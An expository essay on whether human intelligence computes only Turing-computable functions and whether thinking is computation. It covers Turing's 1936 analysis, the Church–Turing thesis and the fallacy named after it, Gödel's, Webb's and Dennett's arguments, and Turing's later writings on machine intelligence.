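# Whether the Functions of Human Intelligence Must Be Computable, and Whether Thinking Is Computation

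## Computable functions and computational processes

In the philosophy of mind, computationalism is the claim that thinking is a process of computation, and that this explains how people reason, perceive, plan and use language. Thomas Hobbes expressed an early version of the idea in 1651, when he wrote that reason "is nothing but reckoning". The idea gained a precise form after 1936, when the English mathematician Alan Turing published an exact account of calculation by rule. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that something like Turing's abstract machine might be a good model of the mind, and Hilary Putnam brought the proposal into philosophy in the 1960s.

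Writers on the subject often confuse computationalism, the claim that thinking is computation, with the computability claim. The computability claim is that a Turing machine could compute the functions that human intelligence carries out, from what a person takes in to what the person does. This claim concerns only results and leaves open the process that produces them, so someone could accept it and still deny that anybody's thinking is computation. The logicians' definition of a function helps explain why.

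### Functions and algorithms

A function pairs each input with exactly one output. In *How minds can be computational systems*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (1998) treats a function as a set of ordered pairs in which no two pairs have the same first member and different second members. This definition does not specify how to get from the input to the output.

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps for producing a function's outputs. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, adds that each step must be unambiguous to whoever or whatever carries it out, and that the algorithm must end after a finite time with the goal accomplished.

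The sorting function pairs every list of numbers with the same numbers in increasing order, so it pairs 7, 2, 5, 1 with 1, 2, 5, 7. One way to compute it is selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to the end of a new list. For these four numbers that takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 comparisons. Another way is merge sort, which starts by cutting the list in half. One comparison turns 7, 2 into 2, 7, and another turns 5, 1 into 1, 5. Merge sort then combines the two short lists by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front, which takes three more comparisons, for a total of 5. For a thousand numbers, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000.

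The methods take different steps but compute the same function. An observer who saw only the input and output lists could discover that the device sorts, but not which method it uses (except perhaps by timing it). A fact about a function therefore differs from a fact about the process behind it. The word "computable" applies to functions, and a function is computable if some Turing machine computes it.

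### A small Turing machine

A Turing machine is an abstract device that works on symbols, much as a person does sums on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes it as having an endless tape of cells and a scanner positioned at one cell at a time. The scanner can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. A finite machine table specifies what happens next for each combination of current state and symbol in the current cell.

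Here is a complete table for a machine that adds one to a binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit, in a state labeled "carry". It can both write and move in a single step, as in most textbooks.

| State | Symbol in the cell | Action |
|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | write 0, move one cell left, stay in "carry" |
| carry | 0 | write 1, halt |
| carry | blank | write 1, halt |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. The scanner finds a 1, writes 0 and moves left, then does the same with the next 1. Now it finds a 0, writes 1 and halts. The tape holds 1100, which is twelve. The third row is for numbers such as 111, where the carry goes past the left end of the numeral. Three rows are enough to compute the function for every whole number, however long the numeral, because the tape never runs out.

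A machine table is a finite string of symbols, so one machine can take another machine's table as its input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the table of any Turing machine and reproduces what that machine would do. The same idea can be used to define a function that no Turing machine can compute.

### The halting function

Some machines halt, as the adding machine does, and others run forever. The halting function takes a program *p* (a machine table) and an input *x*, and its value is 1 if *p* eventually halts on *x* and 0 if it never does. It is a function because it has exactly one value for every program and input.

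Suppose that some machine *H* computes the halting function. Then one could build a machine *q* with *H* as a part. Given a program *p*, *q* uses *H* to determine whether *p* halts when run on its own table. If *H* outputs yes, *q* loops forever, and if *H* outputs no, *q* halts. If *q* halts when run on its own table, *H* must have output yes, so *q* loops forever. If *q* loops forever, *H* must have output no, so *q* halts. Both cases are contradictory, so *H* cannot exist and the halting function is uncomputable.

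The proof shows that no single machine can answer every case correctly, but it doesn't prevent us from settling particular cases. For example, we can easily see that the adding machine above always halts.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the halting problem nor this proof in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit for the proof. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no machine can decide which machines print infinitely many digits. Stephen Kleene gave the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because he also proved that no machine can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting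 problem.

Most functions with infinitely many inputs are uncomputable. Every machine table is a finite string, so all the Turing machines can be put in a list. Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets implies that no such list could include every function on the whole numbers, so there are far more functions than machines.

### The Church–Turing thesis

A proof that no Turing machine can do something is of limited interest if a person with a pencil could do it by some other method. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church faced this problem in 1936. Each wanted to show that no method could decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. For that they needed an exact substitute for the informal idea of a method. Logicians use the phrase "effective method", and *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets four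 conditions on it:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each of which uses a finite number of symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no machinery except paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that human being.

Long multiplication meets all four, and so does the truth-table test in elementary logic, although a person could not finish the test for a long formula in a lifetime. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that every function whose values a person could work out by an effective method is computable, meaning that some Turing machine can compute it. The converse is easy to establish, because a machine table is a list of exact instructions that a person can follow with a pencil without understanding what they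 are for.

The Church–Turing thesis is called a thesis because "effective" is an informal notion, and most logicians doubt that a formal proof can connect an informal notion to a formal one. They still have good reason to accept the thesis. Church's formal definitions look nothing like Turing's machines but pick out exactly the same functions. Kurt Gödel found Church's version unsatisfactory and accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's, which rests on an analysis of what a person does when calculating on paper.

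The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and conditions 3 and 4 describe that person. Together with the halting proof, the thesis implies that nobody could work out every value of the halting function by rote. It does not imply that a person using insight, a brain, or an unfamiliar kind of physical device could not do so. The name is now also used for other claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some of them are "at best very distant relatives" of what Church and Turing proposed. Anyone who cites the Church–Turing thesis as proof that the mind's functions are computable is probably relying on one of these other claims.

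### Two claims about the mind

The computability claim presupposes that what people take in and what they do form a function. James Fetzer, a philosopher who rejects computationalism, objected that a smile or a familiar scent can set off very different thoughts under what appear to be the same conditions. Rapaport replied that the conditions may in fact be different. For the relation to be a function, the input has to include the person's memories and present state along with the smile. If chance plays a part in thinking, the output can be a set of probabilities over possible responses.

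Computationalism is a claim about the process. The classical version holds that core mental processes, such as reasoning and decision-making, are computations of the same general kind that Turing machines carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that defenders of this view think the mind is literally a computing system. They do not think that the mind is a programmable general-purpose computer or that the brain contains a tape. Most would allow for finite memory, many operations at once and some randomness.

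If thinking is computation of Turing's kind, then its functions are computable, but its functions could be computable even if thinking is not computation. Rapaport illustrates this with the solar system. An astronomer can use Kepler's laws of planetary motion to calculate where Mars will be on a given night, so the function from dates to positions is computable, at least to any accuracy the astronomer cares about. Rapaport acknowledges that some people would describe the solar system as computing Kepler's laws, but it is at least as natural to think that the laws are computable and that the planets move without computing anything.

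Rapaport's terminology can mislead here. He thinks "computationalism" ought to name the thesis that cognition (thinking in the broad sense, including perception, language and emotion) is computable, which is the computability claim. He calls the thesis that cognition *is* computation "strong". In *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, the first thesis concerns what the mind does, which a computational description can capture, and the second concerns how the mind does it, which neuroscience has to find out. Cognition must therefore be computable to be computation, but being computable is not enough, and he allows that human cognition "is computable but is not computed". An earlier text by Rapaport dismisses the idea that a program might simulate human behaviour that is not itself computational as "a very weak (if not incoherent) claim". The idea seems coherent, though, because a program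 can simulate the solar system without the solar system being computational.

There are four combinations:

| | The process is a computation | The process is not a computation |
|---|---|---|
| The functions are computable | A pocket calculator; the mind, according to classical computationalists | A planet in its orbit; the mind, on the possibility that Rapaport leaves open |
| The functions are uncomputable | A hypothetical machine that exceeds every Turing machine; a mind that worked like one | The conscious mind, according to Roger Penrose |

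The lower left cell would be a contradiction if "computation" meant only what Turing machines do. But some theorists use the word more widely, to cover imaginary devices that compute the halting function, which no Turing machine can compute. On that usage, a person could hold that thinking is computation and still reject the computability claim. So neither claim settles the other unless we first specify what counts as computing.

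### Penrose's four positions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose sorted opinion in a different way in his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His four positions concern conscious awareness:

- A: All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computations is enough to produce awareness.
- B: The brain's physical action produces awareness. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation alone would not produce awareness.
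- C: The brain's physical action produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate that action properly.
- D: Awareness has no scientific explanation, whether physical or computational.

*Turing and Computationalism* (Mabaquiao, 2014) quotes a passage in which Penrose compares A, B and C using the example of a computer-controlled robot that behaves, through long questioning, exactly as a conscious person would. He explains that a supporter of A must count the robot as conscious, while a supporter of B can accept that it behaves this way but deny that it is conscious. A supporter of C thinks that nobody could build such a robot with a computer alone.

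The philosopher John Searle holds B. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that he rejects "Strong AI", the view that the mind is a computer program, and accepts "Weak AI", the view that computers are useful for simulating the mind. He noted that Penrose rejects both. Penrose holds C. He argues from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems that conscious understanding is not computational. He told Edge, in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, that consciousness is not beyond physics, only "beyond the physics we know now", which separates his view from D. He grants that a computer could do much of what the brain does. But Penrose (1996), replying to critics of the book, denies that computationalism could account even for the *behaviour* of a conscious brain, and so rejects the computability claim.

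A belongs in the upper left cell and C in the lower right, but neither B nor D fits a single cell. B includes the claim that the functions are computable, but it does not settle whether the brain computes, since one could hold that the brain does compute and that something else about it produces awareness. D does not settle even whether the functions are computable. A person could believe that awareness is a permanent mystery and also that a machine could in principle predict everything people do.

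A reviewer for Plus Magazine suspected that Penrose wanted to treat the list as exhaustive so that he could establish his own view by eliminating the others. The list has at least one gap. Rapaport holds that any physical device that carried out cognitive computations would think, even if human beings do not think by computing. Someone could believe that such a device would be conscious and that human thinking is not computation. That person would reject A's claim that all thinking is computation and B's claim that computation alone cannot produce awareness. Rapaport does not believe that human minds work without algorithms, so his opinion is close to A, but his argument doesn't depend on that opinion.

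Rapaport argues for the computability claim as a working hypothesis. Part of his case is that researchers have already written programs for logical reasoning, searching, game playing, much of language, and significant parts of vision and planning. Each working program shows that the function it computes is computable. Extending the claim to the remaining functions is extrapolation, though not unreasonable, and he expects anything left over to be negligible.

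The other part of Rapaport's case is that nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that cognition is uncomputable. He maintains that only a mathematical or logical proof, like the one that settles the halting problem, could show this. I think this part is much weaker than the first, because he also argues that cognition is too vague a notion for any such proof to apply to it, at least until someone defines some aspect of it formally. If he is right, we would expect to have no proof whether or not cognition is computable, so the lack of one is hardly evidence for either answer.

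## Turing's 1936 analysis of calculation, and why it does not cover all thinking

Logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis largely because of an argument in section 9 of Turing's 1936 paper. Turing examined what a person does when calculating on paper and argued that a machine could do the same work. Several steps of the argument hold only for a person calculating by rote, so it does not show that a machine could do whatever a mind can do, though later writers have often taken the argument, or the thesis it supports, to show this.

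### A person with squared paper

Epstein and Carnielli (1989), in *Turing and Post on Computability*, reprint Turing's argument. Turing asks what processes a person can use to compute a number. He imagines someone writing symbols on paper divided into squares, like the pages of a child's arithmetic book. Children use both dimensions of the page when they write one number under another, but Turing thinks that no calculation needs this. He therefore replaces the page with a tape, a single row of squares.

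Turing then limits the person to finitely many different symbols, because in an infinite stock some would differ by arbitrarily little. This limit does not matter much, since the person can use strings of symbols in place of single ones, as we do when we write 17 with two digits.

The person can also see only a limited number of squares at once, and Turing calls this limit B. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. To compare them, a person has to look several times.

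The person's next step also depends on his or her state of mind. Someone in the middle of an addition, for example, may be remembering to carry a one. Turing supposes that only finitely many states of mind need to be taken into account, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. He adds that a person can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols on the tape.

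Turing's last limit is that the person's attention can move at most L squares in one step. He considers the objection that a person might jump straight to a distant square with a special mark. In a mathematical paper, a reader can recognize Theorem 12 at a glance. But a reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 would have to compare the numbers digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil. Finding a square by a long label therefore takes many small steps.

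Turing divides the calculation into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In one step the person either changes a single symbol in a square in view, or looks at a new square no more than L squares away. The person's state of mind may change at the same time. The current state of mind and the symbols in view together determine the next step and the next state of mind.

### A machine that does the same work

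Turing's machine has one internal state for each of the person's states of mind. It scans B squares at a time and can move by up to L squares. Since the state and the symbols in view determine the next step, a finite table can cover every case. Suppose the person uses ten digits and the blank, sees three squares at once, and has 50 relevant states of mind. There are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 ways to fill three squares, so the table needs 50 × 1,331 = 66,550 rows.

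An ordinary Turing machine scans only one square at a time, but it can read the three squares in turn and use its internal states to record what it has read. For each of the person's states of mind, it needs one state for when it has read nothing, 11 for the possible first symbols, and 121 for the possible first two symbols. That makes 133 states for reading, plus more for writing and moving. This works only because the numbers of symbols, visible squares and states of mind are all finite. If any were unlimited, there might be no finite table.

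### Notes in place of states of mind

Turing gave another version of the argument, which does not mention states of mind, in response to a possible objection that a state of mind is nothing like the setting of a machine. A person can always stop calculating, forget all about it and continue later, as long as he or she leaves a note explaining how. Turing supposes that the person never does more than one step at a sitting, so each note must explain how to do one step and how to write the next note.

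A person can add one to a binary number by starting at the rightmost digit and following a single note: "If this square holds 1, write 0, move one square left and leave a copy of this note. If it holds 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop." A different person could carry out each step, and none of them would need to know what the calculation was for.

The note and the symbols on the tape contain everything needed to continue the calculation. Turing combines them into a single string of symbols. Each string determines the next, so a machine can write out the strings in order and get the same result as the person.

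The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reply to the objection. Even if human states of mind have powers that no arrangement of levers and wheels could have, a finite list can specify what the person does in each case, as long as only finitely many of those states matter and the person sees only finitely many arrangements of symbols. A machine can look up each case in that list on its tape without having any of those powers.

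### What the argument establishes

Turing's argument supports the claim that if the limits on his list apply to a person who is calculating, then some Turing machine can do any calculation the person can do. To reach the Church–Turing thesis, we must also accept that the list is accurate. Turing did not think anyone could prove that. He described all such arguments as appeals to intuition, and in 1954 he wrote of a closely related thesis that "Propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

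Some doubts about the list concern its details. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, complained that Turing dismissed two-dimensional paper too briefly. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, concludes that the argument is rigorous for people who work along a line of symbols and extends to very general kinds of diagram, but still doesn't prove the thesis. Sieg instead states the limits as axioms and proves that a Turing machine can reproduce any system that satisfies them. We would then have to judge whether the axioms are true of people who calculate.

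A more important doubt for the philosophy of mind is whether these limits apply to all thinking. Turing allows only finitely many symbols and states of mind because the person calculating must not confuse them. This is a good reason when the person is following rules, because someone who mistakes one symbol for another, or forgets which rule comes next, will get the wrong result. It is a much weaker reason when the person is daydreaming, since daydreaming does not require people to identify their own states of mind correctly.

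Early in the paper, however, Turing also gives the more general reason that human memory is necessarily limited. Chen (2022), in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, treats this remark as the basis of the whole argument. If the limits come from human memory, they may seem to apply to people whatever they are doing. By contrast, the philosopher Oron Shagrir, whom Chen discusses, attributes to Gödel the view that calculation is finite because of what a mechanical procedure is, and that Turing did not need to bring in the limits of the human mind.

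Another passage in the 1936 paper suggests that Turing did not intend to set a limit on what mathematicians can do. He describes a number, δ, whose digits no single Turing machine can print one after another. He says that, as far as anyone knew at the time, people might still be able to calculate as many digits of δ as they liked, though they would need an essentially new method whenever the old one stopped yielding digits.

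### Gödel's objection

The American logician Emil Post, working independently of Turing, published an almost identical analysis in 1936. Post imagined a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking some and erasing the marks in others. He thought the subject revealed something about human beings, and wrote of a discovery in "the limitations of the mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens". Chen suggests that Gödel was responding to Post when he denied that these results put any bounds on human reason.

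In a 1972 note titled "A philosophical error in Turing's work", Gödel interpreted Turing as arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. He objected that Turing had overlooked the fact that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". As people use abstract concepts, they come to understand them more precisely and acquire new ones. At any stage a person has only finitely many concepts and distinguishable states of mind, but these numbers could grow without limit, in which case no finite table would cover the whole process.

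Gödel's example came from set theory, the theory of collections. Set theorists have proposed stronger and stronger axioms of infinity, which assert that larger and larger infinite collections exist. Gödel thought that such axioms make explicit what the concept of a set already contains, so mathematicians find new ones by understanding the concept better. He admitted that nobody yet understood this process well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure.

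In *On mind & Turing's machines*, Sieg (2006) replies that Turing never argued for the claim Gödel attacks. Turing was analysing rote calculation, and carrying out a mechanical procedure should not expand anyone's understanding. A clerk who notices a shortcut halfway through a long multiplication and takes it has stopped following the method. The method has to be complete before the clerk begins, so Turing can treat the clerk's mind as static.

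This reply is convincing, and Gödel agreed with Turing on this point, having written that Turing established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt". The logician Stephen Kleene dismissed Gödel's suggestion as "pie in the sky", arguing that an algorithm is a set of instructions that one person can communicate in full to another before the work starts. Chen thinks that Kleene misunderstood Gödel, who was looking for a kind of mental procedure that is *not* an algorithm. The objection therefore does not undermine the analysis of rote calculation, but it is a reason to doubt that the analysis covers everything people do with their minds.

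Gödel's objection doesn't show that thinking goes beyond what Turing machines can do, however. The logician Hao Wang pointed out that the question depends on how the mind develops, not on how many states it has. We could write a program that repeatedly replaces its own table with a longer one according to a fixed rule. The number of its states would grow without limit, but everything it did would still be computable, because a universal machine could apply the rule and then follow each new table. The same would be true of a mind that developed in a computable way. Gödel would therefore need to show that the mind's development follows no computable rule, and his axioms of infinity were at most a promising candidate for such a development.

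Gödel also told Wang that extending Turing's argument to the whole mind would require two assumptions. The first is that there is no mind separate from matter, which Gödel rejected as a prejudice of the time. The second is that the brain works basically like a digital computer, or alternatively that the observable consequences of physical laws have only limited precision. He thought the claim about the brain was very likely true and the one about precision practically certain. Neither assumption follows from Turing's analysis of how clerks calculate.

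### The Church–Turing fallacy

In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland collects passages in which philosophers and cognitive scientists credit Turing with a result about all machines or all minds. The underlying mistake is to suppose that computationalism, or the weaker view that Turing machines can simulate mental capacities, follows from the Church–Turing thesis once we assume that the mind is a mechanism. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, credits Copeland with naming this the "Church–Turing fallacy".

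In 1991 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that human beings are finite systems whose responses come from the mechanical operation of natural forces, so according to Church's thesis a Turing machine ought to be able to simulate human behaviour. But the thesis applies only to functions that a person could work out by an effective method. McGee's argument therefore depends on the further premise that a person with a pencil could work out by rote whatever natural forces produce. That premise may be true, but neither Church nor Turing argued for it in 1936.

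The mistake is easier to make because the word "mechanical" has two meanings. Logicians use "mechanical procedure" to mean an effective method, while in ordinary English anything a machine does is mechanical. Someone who confuses them will think it obvious that a machine can carry out only effective methods.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the design of early computers, may have been the first to commit the fallacy. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts described networks of simplified neurons which, if given a tape, can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Von Neumann concluded in 1951 that a finite network of this kind can produce any behaviour that someone can describe "completely and unambiguously" in words. He thought the only difficulty in principle would arise if we could not describe the behaviour.

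Piccinini finds von Neumann's phrase ambiguous. If describing a behaviour means specifying which output goes with each input, von Neumann's claim is false, because one sentence can specify the halting function, which no Turing machine, and therefore no such network, can compute. If it means giving exact steps that a person could follow by rote to produce the behaviour, the claim is true, but someone would have to show that such a description of human behaviour exists.

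Turing showed that a universal machine can do whatever any *Turing machine* can do, which is easy to misremember as a claim about machines in general. In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who specialize in the brain, wrote in *Scientific American* that a standard digital computer can compute any "rule-governed" function, given the right program and enough time and memory. They took this to mean that it can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". But a device that showed a green light for programs that halt and a red light for programs that don't would respond systematically, and no digital computer could always match its responses. Copeland points out that Turing's work therefore implies the opposite of what the Churchlands said.

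In 1980 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, argued that there is a most general kind of machine, because the very different definitions of computability proposed by Turing, Church, Post and others all turned out to pick out the same functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is a fallacy, because the definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can calculate by an effective method. Their agreement is evidence that they captured this, but not that no machine could do more.

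Newell used this inference to argue that a universal machine with enough memory can imitate any other system, and so could be generally intelligent. As Copeland notes, a universal machine can imitate only systems whose behaviour is computable. Newell therefore needed to assume that the behaviour of intelligent systems is computable, and his only support for this was his appeal to Church and Turing.

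Some critics of computationalism also commit the fallacy. Searle, who denies that the mind is a program, argued in 1992 that a digital computer could still simulate the operations of the brain. He thought this "follows trivially" from Church's thesis, which he stated as the claim that a digital computer can simulate anything that has "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps".

Copeland answers with imaginary machines that represent numbers by exact amounts of electric charge. One triples any number by adding the charge to itself and then adding the original charge again. The steps are precise, but if no Turing machine can print the digits of the original number, none can print the digits of the answer. A Turing machine could still approximate the answer, so a stronger example is a machine that determines whether two numbers are equal. It reverses the sign of one charge, adds the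 two and tests whether any charge remains. A Turing machine that works through the digits can never be sure that two numbers are equal, because they might differ at some later digit.

These machines would need charges that can take any exact value, which may not exist in the real world. They still refute Searle's version of the thesis, which covers anything that has precise steps. If Searle meant only steps that a person could follow by rote, the thesis does apply, but he gave no reason to think the brain's operations consist of such steps. His conclusion that the brain can be simulated may well be true, but it would be true because of facts about the brain, so it isn't trivial.

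### Closing the gap

One can legitimately apply the Church–Turing thesis to the mind after showing that mental processes are effective. In 1987 the philosopher R. J. Nelson argued that human cognitive processes are effective and therefore, by the thesis, recursive, which means computable. The difficult part is defending the premise that they are effective. Judson Webb and Daniel Dennett both tried to do so by general reasoning, without waiting for psychology and neuroscience to settle the matter, and Piccinini replied to both.

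Piccinini uses the term "computationalism" in a misleading way. His article first defines it as the view that inner computations explain mental capacities, which is the usual meaning. But to bring in the Church–Turing thesis, he restates it as (C): "The functions from neural inputs to neural outputs are Turing-computable." This is the computability claim applied to the brain. It does not mention inner computations or explanation, and it could be true of a brain that computes nothing. Some of Piccinini's replies are objections to (C), while others are objections only to computationalism in the usual sense.

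### Webb's argument

In 1980 Webb took Turing's limits on the calculating person and applied them to everything people do. He listed four conditions:

1. A person can be in only finitely many internal states, whether mental or physical.
2. A person can distinguish only finitely many states of the environment.
3. A person's memory is a function. The current internal state and the current state of the environment together determine the next internal state.
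4. People have a finite stock of elementary behaviours. The current internal state and the state of the environment determine which one occurs, and all behaviour consists of finite sequences of them.

The environment here plays the role of the symbols on the tape in Turing's argument. If all four conditions hold, a finite table describes the person as one described the clerk. Piccinini adds that the person must go through only finitely many states and elementary behaviours in a finite time. With that addition the argument is valid, so if all the conditions hold, human behaviour is computable.

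Webb presented the list as a challenge, writing that disproving one of the conditions would be enough to show that a human being is not a Turing machine. Piccinini replies that Webb has not given good reason to believe the conditions. The first condition relies on Turing's point that a person would confuse states that were too similar. Someone who is calculating must be able to replace each state with written instructions, and finite instructions can distinguish only finitely many states. But this doesn't limit how many states people have when they aren't calculating. Neuroscientists routinely use equations in which a neuron's state varies continuously and so has infinitely many possible values.

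The second condition has the same problem, because Turing was concerned only with how many symbols a calculating person can tell apart. Webb noted that the condition would follow if physics allowed only finitely many states of the environment, but he gave no reason to think that it does. He supported the fourth condition by saying that it is hard to imagine evolution beginning with anything but simple mechanical organisms. Piccinini answers that our failure to imagine something is hardly conclusive evidence.

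Piccinini's main reply to the third condition is that computability may be irrelevant to explaining how human memory works. This is a reasonable objection to computationalism, but it does not affect the computability claim, because a function can be computable even if that fact does not help explain memory.

Webb's argument therefore still holds as a conditional, but its premises are unproven. Piccinini does not show that they are false. Scientists also use continuous equations for systems made of separate particles, so the equations of neuroscience do not prove that the brain has infinitely many states that affect behaviour. The finiteness conditions would be much more plausible if physics limited the precision of everything observable, as Gödel suspected, but Turing gave a different reason for them.

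Refuting one of Webb's conditions would not refute the computability claim either, because the conditions are sufficient for computable behaviour but not necessary. Wang's developing mind, for example, would violate the first condition because the number of its states has no limit, but its behaviour could still be computable.

### Dennett's argument

Dennett's argument in his 1978 book *Brainstorms* starts from what makes a good psychological explanation. Suppose a psychologist explains vision by saying that a part of the brain looks at the images from the eyes and recognizes what is in them. This explains nothing, because that part would need the ability the psychologist set out to explain. Philosophers call such a part a homunculus, meaning "little man". A psychologist may use homunculi temporarily, provided that simpler and less intelligent parts eventually explain what each one does.

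The argument goes as follows:

1. A complete psychology must not rely on unexplained intelligence.
2. Its most basic parts must therefore perform tasks that require no intelligence.
3. A task that requires no intelligence is one that "any fool can do", so there is an effective method for it.
4. By the Church–Turing thesis, every such task is computable.

Dennett concluded that AI is "the study of all possible modes of intelligence", since a programmer could in principle write a program for anything that a good psychology describes. He acknowledged that this assumes that the Church–Turing thesis is true and that a complete psychology is possible. He accepted that nobody can prove either assumption, but thought both very reasonable.

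Copeland objects to the third step. An electrical component that adds two exact charges needs no intelligence, so an engineer can use one without hiding a little man inside it. But if charge can take any value, a Turing machine cannot reproduce what the component does. By tasks that "any fool can do", Dennett meant tasks a person does by following instructions. A physical part can work without intelligence or instructions, so the thesis might not apply to it.

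Piccinini distinguishes two kinds of psychological theory. Some state a procedure, much like a computer program, that people are thought to carry out. Others describe a set of parts, what each part does, and how they work together, without any procedure. The ban on homunculi applies to both kinds, and the psychologist Fred Attneave stated it in 1961 without mentioning effective methods or the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis, however, is relevant only to theories that state procedures.

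For those theories, Piccinini accepts Dennett's argument. If a psychologist says that people solve certain problems by following a procedure that no Turing machine could follow, and refuses to give instructions for it, Dennett would be right to say that the psychologist is relying on a homunculus. The psychologist could answer this objection by giving a mechanical explanation of how people follow the procedure, but a successful explanation would refute the Church–Turing thesis.

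The rest of Dennett's argument depends on a different premise, that every unintelligent part a brain could actually contain does something computable. Copeland's component is not a strong reason to doubt this, because it requires infinitely precise charges and nobody has found anything like that in a brain. But neither the thesis nor the ban on homunculi implies the premise. To find out whether it is true, we would have to examine what neurons do and what the laws of physics allow.

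## What Turing said about brains and thinking machines

Turing's 1936 analysis covers only people calculating by rote. Between 1948 and 1952 he wrote and spoke about the rest of thinking, and argued that a digital computer could in principle match it. He also stated something close to the computability claim, either as a belief or as a condition that an argument needed, but he never claimed to have proved it. Scholars still disagree about whether he also held that thinking is computation.

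### Discipline and initiative

In 1948 Turing wrote the report "Intelligent Machinery" for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he had designed an early computer. He thought that intelligence requires both discipline and initiative. Discipline means carrying out instructions exactly, as the clerk in the 1936 paper does, and computers already had it. In a 1950 manual for the computer at Manchester University, Turing wrote that such machines do what a human operator could do "in a disciplined but unintelligent manner". Initiative is whatever else an intelligent person has. Turing did not define it, but he saw the task as finding out what it is in people and then copying it in machines.

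Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* that Turing suggested initiative could come from systems whose algorithms nobody had consciously designed. One such system was an "unorganised machine", a network of simple logical components that a teacher would train to do something useful. He thought a newborn child's cortex was a machine of this kind. He also proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search", an early version of the genetic algorithm.

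Nobody plans the final behaviour of these systems, but it is still computable. Turing wanted to run them as programs on an ordinary digital computer. Hodges concludes that by then Turing believed that a mind following no conscious rule was still carrying out a computable process. In the 1930s Turing had described mathematicians' "intuition" as something no fixed set of rules captures. Hodges thinks this idea disappeared from Turing's work after the war.

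Turing also noted that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, because its rules would have to change while also describing everything it would ever do. He answered that the rules describing how the machine responds, whatever its history, never change, and that learning alters only less basic rules. Wang later made much the same point about the developing mind that Gödel described. Trained networks therefore show that unplanned behaviour can be computable, but they do not settle whether human initiative is computable too.

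### What a digital computer can imitate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether some imaginable digital computer would do well in a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

Turing allowed only digital computers to play the imitation game, and he defended this restriction by explaining how much they can imitate. Digital computers are discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His simpler example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one particular position. Because the wheel has three positions and the lever has two settings, a table with six entries describes the machine completely. A computer that stores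 this table can calculate whether the lamp will be on at any later time, given the wheel's starting position and a record of the lever's settings.

Every machine with finitely many states has a table like this, though some tables would be enormous. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer had about 10<sup>50,000</sup> possible states. A digital computer with enough storage and speed could use the table of any such machine to give the same replies, so an interrogator could not tell the two apart. Turing called digital computers universal for this reason. So if any discrete-state machine could do well in the game, a suitably programmed digital computer could too.

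This mathematical result does not show that the human brain is a discrete-state machine. Turing wrote that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because "Everything really moves continuously". A light switch passes through positions between off and on, but we ignore them because they rarely matter. To apply the result to people, one would have to show that the brain's in-between states don't matter either.

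### The nervous system and the differential analyser

Turing considered this problem as an objection to his own view. According to the objection, a discrete-state machine, which moves in jumps, cannot mimic the nervous system, because a small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the outgoing impulse. Turing had already pointed out that small causes can have large effects in the physical world. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete-state machines don't have this sensitivity.

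He agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, but he argued that an interrogator could not take advantage of the difference. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities and whose answers are slightly inexact. Suppose the interrogator asks for the value of π, which is about 3.1416. A digital computer can't predict exactly what a particular analyser would reply, but it can choose an answer at random with suitable probabilities:

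| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The interrogator would find it very hard to tell this computer from a real analyser. At best, the computer computes the function from questions to the probabilities of different answers, not the function from questions to the analyser's actual answers. Computing the probabilities is reasonable if chance plays a part in thinking.

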